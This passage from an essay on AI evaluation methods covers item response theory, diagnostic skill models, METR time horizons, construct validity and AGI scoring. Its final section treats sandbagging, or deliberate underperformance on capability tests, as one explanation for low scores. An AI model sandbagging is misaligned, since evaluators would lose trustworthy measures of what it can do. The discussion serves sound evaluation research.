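A single *θ* also hides differences between kinds of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using a method based on item response theory. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version fitted only to software engineering benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Which model ranks as more capable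 therefore depends on which benchmarks go into the fit. Gaps this small also need error bars, and Epoch has since changed its statistical method partly for that reason. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version that has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

### Several skills instead of one ability

Cognitive diagnostic models replace the continuous scale of ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. The analyst first decides which skills each question requires. If the test-taker has those skills, the chance of a right answer is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. Otherwise, it is *g*, the chance of getting the answer right through a lucky guess or a shortcut.

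The analyst also has to decide how skills combine. Let *Sₖ* be 1 if the test-taker has skill *k* and 0 if not, and let the products below run over the skills that the question draws on. In one version, called DINA, the test-taker needs all of them, so the requirement is met when

*η* = ∏ *Sₖ* = 1

In the other version, called DINO, any one of them is enough, as when a problem has several possible solutions:

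*η* = 1 − ∏ (1 − *Sₖ*) = 1

This choice can change what we learn from a single wrong answer. Suppose a troubleshooting question draws on knowledge of cell culture and the ability to interpret control experiments. We know the AI model can't interpret controls, and we think there is a 50% chance that it has the cell culture knowledge. Let *s* be 0.1 and *g* be 0.25. The AI model gets the question wrong.

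If the question requires both skills, the AI model was likely to fail it whether or not it knows cell culture, so our estimate stays at 50%. If either skill is enough, an AI model that knows cell culture would fail only 10% of the time, while one that doesn't would fail 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the same mark then lowers the chance that the model knows cell culture to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.75), or about 12%.

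Jo and Wilson also describe Bayesian network skill models, in which some skills depend on others. For example, knowledge of cell culture might depend on general knowledge of biology, so a wrong answer about one lowers the estimate for the other.

### One set of answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the same marks. They tested seven small open-source language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks. Four of the tasks came from LMEntry, a benchmark of very simple language tasks, such as choosing which of two words has more letters or comes first in the alphabet. The other four, from BIG-Bench Hard, required judging causes, recommending films, recognizing invalid arguments and spotting sarcasm. To account for the effects of phrasing, they asked each question in 20 variations.

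The variations in wording affected accuracy even before any theory of ability was applied. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the variations by up to 15 points, in either direction. On the causal task, two pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. In a smaller check with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences on the film task were at most about eight points. All of these models are old, so the figures don't show how sensitive current models are, but they do show that a ranking can depend on a choice of wording that nobody considered part of the measurement.

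Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the seven models in the same order. However, one Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and an LMEntry task about word categories, and item response theory gave it a lower estimated ability on sarcasm. The category questions were harder, so the same share of right answers indicated more ability.

The two skill models' scores differed most for social reasoning. In Jo and Wilson's diagnostic model, recommending a film requires social reasoning, among other skills. The tested AI models did badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their social reasoning scores. The Bayesian network had an extra skill, world knowledge, which affected film recommendations and causal judgments directly and also supported social reasoning. It could therefore attribute many of the failures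 to a lack of knowledge about films. Since the AI models did comparatively well at spotting sarcasm, their social reasoning scores were markedly higher under the network.

The marks alone can't show which explanation is right, but further tests could. If a model knows the films' plots and audiences and still recommends badly, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Jo and Wilson chose the skill structures for demonstration and do not defend either as the true one, so their experiment doesn't show how good these models are at social reasoning, or whether a fitted "social reasoning" score corresponds to any real attribute. It does show that a low score for a skill, which looks like an empirical result, can come from leaving another skill out of the equations. They recommend that evaluators check their conclusions under other plausible theories, and provide an Evaluation Card on which evaluators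 can declare their choices.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A scoring rule can also determine whether progress looks gradual or sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. This worried people concerned with safety because it suggested that tests of current models might give no warning of what the next ones could do.

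Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, and the AI model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. If the answer earns a mark only when all ten symbols are right, the expected score is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Score per symbol | Score for whole answers |
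|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

The per-symbol score rises steadily, while the whole-answer score barely moves and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that sharp jumps in arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT-3 models became much smoother when the scoring counted how many symbols were wrong. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, the larger collection that BIG-Bench Hard comes from, appeared under just two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the right option was the most probable.

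The jump in whole answers is still real despite this result. A phone number with nine of its ten digits right is of little use, so someone who needs the complete number should care about the steep curve. Schaeffer and his co-authors undermined only the inference from a steep curve to a sudden change inside the AI model.

Later work found that their explanation accounts for some sudden jumps but not all of them, because some remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared AI models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On several tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, even under smooth metrics. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found another reason why multiple-choice scores are hard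 to forecast, which is that the mark depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a research non-profit, made the best-known current attempt to give ability a meaningful unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which rates an AI model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

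For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length *t*:

*P*(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

This model is a form of item response theory that uses the logarithm of human completion time as a proxy for difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

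Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and the slope is 0.7 per doubling of task length. For an 80% chance of success, the number inside σ has to be about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives about two, so the task length has to be halved twice from an hour, and the 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. With a slope of 1.4 per doubling, one halving is enough, and the 80% horizon is about 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had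 mixed results on the rest. This is much closer to the AI model that repeats its answers than to the one with an equal chance on every question. The horizon is an average over a population of tasks, so it depends heavily on which tasks METR chose.

The original suite had 170 tasks. METR expanded it to 228 in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, and METR (2026) wrote that the work had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks. AI models soon reached the limit of that version too. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, above which METR calls its measurements with this suite unreliable.

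On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

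### How far the curve affects the horizon

METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) demonstrated the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons with every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

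*How to game the METR plot* made an earlier criticism about the other end of the curve. It pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It attributed the low estimate to the model's failure on every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. At the time, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long.

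METR tried several other analyses of Claude Opus 4.6, with these results:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, with an adjustment for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The private-task figure is lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the gap just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. The adjustment for noise is rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and the estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Most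 of the alternatives give horizons within METR's confidence intervals, which are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated the relation without assuming it was a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. An AI model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large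 on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a standard curve on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual AI models the improvement was too uncertain to establish. Across the whole suite, how long a task takes humans still strongly predicted how hard it is for AI. But repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same task tended to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, each with the chance of success given by the standard curve, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Extra attempts at one task therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would, so one of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models gives them less weight.

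Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the ability estimates from their statistical model without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. The researchers suggest that METR's chart may have been tracking this general ability, even though its axis is in minutes and hours.

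The match also affects how we should describe progress. On METR's axis, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every few months, while the same results on the ability scale rise in a roughly straight line over time. Neither description is wrong, but "exponential" describes growth in hours of human work, and ability measured on another scale need not grow exponentially.

### Growth rates and other kinds of work

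The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

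If METR's professionals took twice as long as real experts on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. It would change if the percentage error grew with task length. For example, if long tasks were overestimated more than short ones, so that the true lengths were the recorded lengths raised to the power 0.9, a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, because METR might have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. METR has a similar concern, since most of its longer tasks have only estimated times.

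A horizon measured on software tasks does not measure ability in other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people who share the chart often suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also warns that its tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and automatic marking, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

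The November update included work that requires more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI models intensively on tasks that a program can mark, but such training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Nobody could have predicted these results on judgment tasks from a time horizon of a working week on tasks that a program can mark.

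## What gives a capability word such as "reasoning" its meaning

A statistical model can estimate how much of an ability an AI model has, but someone has to name the ability. In item response theory, the estimate of *θ* is the same whether we call it troubleshooting skill, textbook recall or skill at multiple-choice tests. Yet readers infer far more from the name than from the number. If we hear that a colleague is good at laboratory troubleshooting, we expect her to cope when the laboratory buys a different incubator. The 62 matches don't establish that the AI model could cope with a similar change.

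Psychologists have argued about this step for decades, because nobody can see anxiety or intelligence directly either. Their three main accounts of construct validity differ on what would justify the name, and therefore on what evidence the troubleshooting test still lacks.

### Meaning from a network of expected relations

An employer who asks job applicants to manipulate blocks only wants to predict how well they will work, so the employer can check the test against their later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no such definitive standard. If a test of "compulsive rigidity" disagrees with a psychiatrist's rating, the rating may be wrong, because the psychiatrist has also seen only a sample of the patient's behaviour.

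In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that we make clear what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws can be rough statistical tendencies. They can connect constructs with each other or with things people can observe, but at least some must involve observations.

Suppose, in their example, that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over exams. Further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking.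 The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which counts against ambition. Anxiety is now the better explanation, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern.

To use this account for the troubleshooting test, evaluators would first have to write down what they expect of the skill. They might expect AI models with more of the skill to diagnose faults without answer options and to choose more informative checks. They might also expect the skill to have little to do with how well a model writes poetry. These expectations can't be tested with a single score of 62, because a correlation needs many test-takers. The evaluators would have to give the 100 questions and several other tests to a few dozen AI models.

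Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to use such correlations to set limits on how much of the difference in scores a construct explains. Suppose we define troubleshooting skill as independent of textbook recall, but scores on our questions correlate 0.8 with scores on a recall test. The square of 0.8 is 0.64, so at least 64% of the reliable differences in score are unrelated to the skill, which can explain at most 36%. If the scores also correlate 0.5 with success at finding planted faults in real experiments, squaring 0.5 gives a tentative lower limit of 25%. The upper limit depends on the definition, because someone who counts recall as part of troubleshooting has no reason to subtract the 64%.

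Another way to check whether a test measures intellectual ability is to coach pupils for it. The test still works as a measure if their schoolwork improves along with their scores, but it is a poor one if only the scores improve. Evaluators could similarly train the AI model on practice questions until it matches the answer key on 85 of the 100, then check whether it has become better at diagnosing faults from a laboratory's own notes.

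The network can eventually give people reason to reject the evidence they started with. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury column seemed promising partly because it rose when things felt hotter. The thermometer then gave more regular results than touch, for example when people measured melting points, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why. If a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, we now trust the thermometer. Scores on a troubleshooting test might likewise match experts' opinions of AI models at first and eventually become more trustworthy than those opinions.

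On this account, public claims about AI capabilities can be hard to validate because people may use the same capability word differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that validation can't be public unless the people using the construct accept substantially the same network. They also admitted that psychology's sketchy networks left the meaning of its constructs loose, and the network for "reasoning" in AI models is even sketchier.

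### Evidence for an interpretation and a use

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted the focus from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. They argued that we should ask whether evidence and reasonable assumptions support a particular interpretation and use of a score. Messick also included the ethical consequences of that use. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares their account with its rivals in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026).

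Suppose a laboratory manager wants to use the AI model to give technicians a second opinion. She needs evidence that the 100 questions resemble the faults her laboratory has, and that technicians can describe those faults well enough in writing. She also needs to know how the model fails on the other 38 questions. If a confident wrong answer leads a technician to throw away a healthy culture, 62% may not be good enough, even if it measures the skill very well. A teacher who wants practice questions checked before class needs much less, since he can correct the mistakes himself. The score could therefore be valid for the teacher's purpose but not for the manager's.

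This account is practical and doesn't require deciding whether AI models really have skills, but it makes validity very broad. A dispute over whether 62% is good enough for the manager is partly about the cost of cell cultures, and settling it would not tell us what troubleshooting skill is. Freiesleben objects that the account gives little help in working out what a complex construct means. He points out that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a supporting nomological network.

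### An attribute that causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that the debate over validity had become too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, researchers should assess validity by studying how the attribute affects the answers, rather than by looking at correlations with other attributes.

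The troubleshooting test shows why someone might prefer the causal account. Larger AI models with more training data may be better at almost everything, so their scores on troubleshooting, recall and fault-finding would all rise together. These correlations could fit our network even if textbook recall alone produced the matches on our 100 questions. On the causal account, the test would then measure recall, regardless of what else rises with it.

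To support the claim about skill, researchers would have to identify something in the AI model that can properly be called that skill and show that changing it changes the scores. For example, they might find internal components that are active when the model compares possible causes of a fault, disable them, and see whether troubleshooting scores fall while recall scores stay the same. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can change a model's parameters, training data or context and rerun the test from a fresh start.

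Establishing that an attribute exists can take a long time. In 1974 psychologists began to propose that, in addition to short-term memory, people have a working memory that manipulates information as well as holding it. Sühr and colleagues write that psychologists needed decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but distinct.

The choice between the accounts can change what an evaluator is entitled to report. Suppose the correlations are all as expected, the score predicts how useful the AI model is to technicians, and nobody has found a mechanism behind the answers. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the evaluator could report troubleshooting skill, relative to the stated network. On Messick and Kane's, she could recommend the AI model to the laboratory. On Borsboom's, she could not yet say that the test measures troubleshooting skill.

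### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben thinks the network account suits current AI research best. In his view, the causal account requires more than anyone can provide. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have found mechanisms for fairly narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not a robust mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning. He considers it too restrictive to wait for such a mechanism before attributing reasoning to AI models, because capability words help people describe and predict what the models do.

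Freiesleben sets out a four-step procedure, using reasoning as the example. Researchers first define the network, before they write any questions. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from the correlations among people's scores on many tests. The theory has three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and long-term memory in the middle, and a general factor called *g* at the top. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. The network also specifies how reasoning relates to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be independent of emotional intelligence.

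The second step is to build a test for each narrow task. For continuing sequences, one item might be to find the number that follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items must represent the task and must not appear in the AI model's training data. Two independently written tests of sequence continuation should rank AI models similarly. If someone uses reasoning scores to choose an AI model for filling in tax forms, the scores should predict how well it fills them in.

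Researchers then combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning and compare its correlations with those the network predicts. If reasoning scores are unrelated to working memory, the test may have missed part of reasoning. If they correlate strongly with emotional intelligence, the test may also measure something other than reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this kind of check to 56 AI benchmarks.

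The last step is to resolve conflicts between the network and the results. Some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory, which is unexpected under CHC theory. Either the tests or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them carefully. But researchers can also legitimately revise the network, which changes what "reasoning" means.

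Borsboom objects to this approach because a network can give a word a meaning without guaranteeing that the word refers to anything. He and his co-authors also doubted that psychology's networks were rich enough to single out one attribute each, since several attributes might fit the same correlations. Freiesleben replies that psychologists had thin networks because they could rarely give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running more benchmarks on the same AI models is easy. He answers the complaint that correlations are never enough by arguing that a real cause would produce correlations, so checking for them is at least necessary. If no such cause exists, a good fit still gives people some justification for using the psychological word.

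The first reply is weaker than it looks, because more benchmarks add little if the AI models differ mainly in one respect. Sühr and colleagues point out that correlations between benchmarks might reflect only the amount of computing used in training. Many publicly available AI models are also variants of a few originals, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer independent cases. Freiesleben's second reply is sound, but it supports only the claim that an AI model's scores fit the pattern we call reasoning in people. It leaves open whether the pattern has the same cause in both.

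### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues object to giving language models tests borrowed from psychology and education. If a heart rate monitor on a robot arm displays 0, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. In their view, a language model's results on an IQ test or a personality questionnaire can be just as misleading.

Their argument rests on how psychologists calibrate tests. In a simple version, the answer to item *i* depends on a trait *ξ*:

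*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

Here *αᵢ* is a constant and *εᵢ* is noise. The loading *λᵢ* is how strongly answers to the item vary with the trait. Psychologists estimate the loadings from a sample of people, and the estimates may not hold outside the population that the sample came from. To compare two groups, psychologists need measurement invariance, which means test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

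Suppose our 100 questions came from an exam for laboratory technicians, and a technician and the AI model both match the answer key on 62. The technician may have missed the questions about rare faults. The AI model may have answered those correctly, because they are in textbooks, and missed questions about how a spoiled culture looks and smells. The exam board knows from experience what a technician who scores 62 can do at the bench, but not what an AI model with the same score can do, because the model reached that total by answering different questions correctly.

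Sühr and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a personality questionnaire. One item, which psychologists use to measure open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25. Squaring these figures shows that open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. They conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

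The experiment is weaker than the argument because the human figure comes from differences between people, while the AI figure comes from differences between repeated runs of one AI model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, her answers would vary with mood and inattention, and the usual loadings might not appear either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one AI model as a population is disputable. Testing many AI models instead would require deciding what a representative sample of them is. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the test concerned personality rather than ability. Still, the result shows that a calibration based on humans can fail for an AI model, so anyone who says that it holds for an AI model's reasoning has to check.

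The two sides are closer than the title *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* suggests. Sühr and colleagues also recommend nomological networks, and they say that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to make sense within the network for humans. Freiesleben expects that a network for AI may end up different from CHC theory. They differ over where to start. Freiesleben would begin with the human network, because people who hear "reasoning" will assume the human meaning anyway. Sühr and colleagues would rather look for how AI models differ from each other and define new constructs for those differences. Anxiety, for example, might be meaningless for AI models, and they might have important traits that people lack.

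Starting from the human meaning of a word like "reasoning" seems reasonable in research, where a failed correlation is a useful result, but it is riskier in a press release. When researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, readers could easily conclude that AI was ready for legal work. A judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool had made up.

### A score for general intelligence

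*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to quantify artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper specifies tasks in ten domains, based on human tests, and each domain counts for 10% of the total. An AI model that can do every task scores 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These scores show how a theory can be turned into a number, but both models are too old for the scores to describe current AI.

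| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists specified the structure of CHC theory before anyone used it to judge AI. This is an advantage because nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing an AI model fail at it. But the paper treats the adaptation of the tests and the weights as separate choices made for AI, and asks for their disclosure. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weightings could be reasonable.

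Some of those choices are about which abilities to count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. His list treats long-term storage and retrieval, which are two of the ten domains, as one ability. If we merge them, average their scores and weight the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's total rises to 61%.

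Someone else might merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, on the grounds that AI models do well in all three by drawing on vast training data. That would leave eight domains, and weighting them equally would lower GPT-5's score to 47%. McGrew's list also includes six physical, sensory or specialized abilities, such as touch and smell, that the AGI score leaves out. Adding these six to the original ten domains and giving GPT-5 zero for each would lower its score to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total weight because the body is important in human cognition.

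| How the domains count | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |
| Six more abilities added, with a score of zero | 17% | 36% |

GPT-5 scores well above GPT-4 in every row, so it shows progress under any weighting, but the claim that it was more than halfway to AGI depends on the weighting used.

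An average also assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects this assumption, because an AI model that can't store any new memories is not general, however good its mathematics. He considers a family of averages:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%, compared with 16% for the geometric mean alone.

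That 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so the true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny constant, and his result is consistent with a constant of one millionth of full marks. If we use one hundredth instead, the geometric mean of the published profile is about 39%. CHC theory gives no reason to prefer either constant. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. By our calculation, its ordinary average would be 60%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 54%, so anyone tracking progress with the geometric mean would think that AI had improved suddenly.

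Hendrycks and colleagues share some of Fourati's worry. They warn that an AI model with a total score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

But even a single score in the profile depends on a theory. GPT-5 got seven of the ten points for reasoning: two out of two for deduction, two out of four for induction, two out of two for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), one out of one for planning, and none out of one for adapting to unstated rules. Its reasoning score would fall from 70% to about 63% if theory of mind were counted as social understanding instead. The score would be 40% if reasoning meant mainly the discovery of new rules, so that only induction and adaptation counted, and 100% if it meant deduction.

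### How benchmark writers define their terms

The AGI score at least comes with a detailed definition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how often benchmarks come with one. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model then screened out unsuitable articles, and 29 experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445. The experts answered the same set of questions about each one, including what the test was meant to measure, how its items were chosen and what evidence the article gave that the test worked.

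Reasoning was among the most common targets, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the thing had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still much better than none, because readers can see which network or theory they are being asked to accept. In 61% of the articles, the target was described as a combination of several abilities, and a single total for such a target can hide the same kind of differences as the AGI score.

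The review found weaknesses in the evidence as well:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used exact matching to score at least some answers | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
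| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, comparing a benchmark with similar ones is close to the minimum evidence needed, but about two thirds of the articles didn't do this. Messick and Kane would look for evidence about the intended use, but fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate because most articles had only one main reviewer, and when two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and it stops at 2024, so it doesn't show whether practice has improved since.

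Bean and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to show what a good definition can and can't do. Its creators described the problems precisely and said that they were useful for probing "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues judged it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although AI models have probably seen some of its questions in training. They were less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. An AI model could fail one because it misread a sentence or multiplied wrongly. To find out how much of the score comes from reasoning, they suggested rating how much each problem demands of each skill.

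## Telling ability from willingness in capability and safety scores

Suppose a second AI model takes the 100 troubleshooting questions and matches the key on only 28, about what guessing would produce with four options each. The score has at least three possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model can't troubleshoot. It may also have the ability but have declined to use it, for example because its developer trained it to avoid anything that looks like a question about pathogens. Or the evaluators may have elicited the ability badly, with a confusing prompt or too little room to work through each problem.

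The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among large AI developers, advises evaluators to check whether low scores reflect limited capability, refusal or "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance). A single wrong answer is even harder to interpret, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation rather than a diagnosis of why the model failed.

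By Bayes' rule, the low score does little to distinguish the three accounts. Suppose an evaluator gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 before the test, and estimates how likely a low score would be under each.

| Account | Weight before | Chance of a low score | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.67 |
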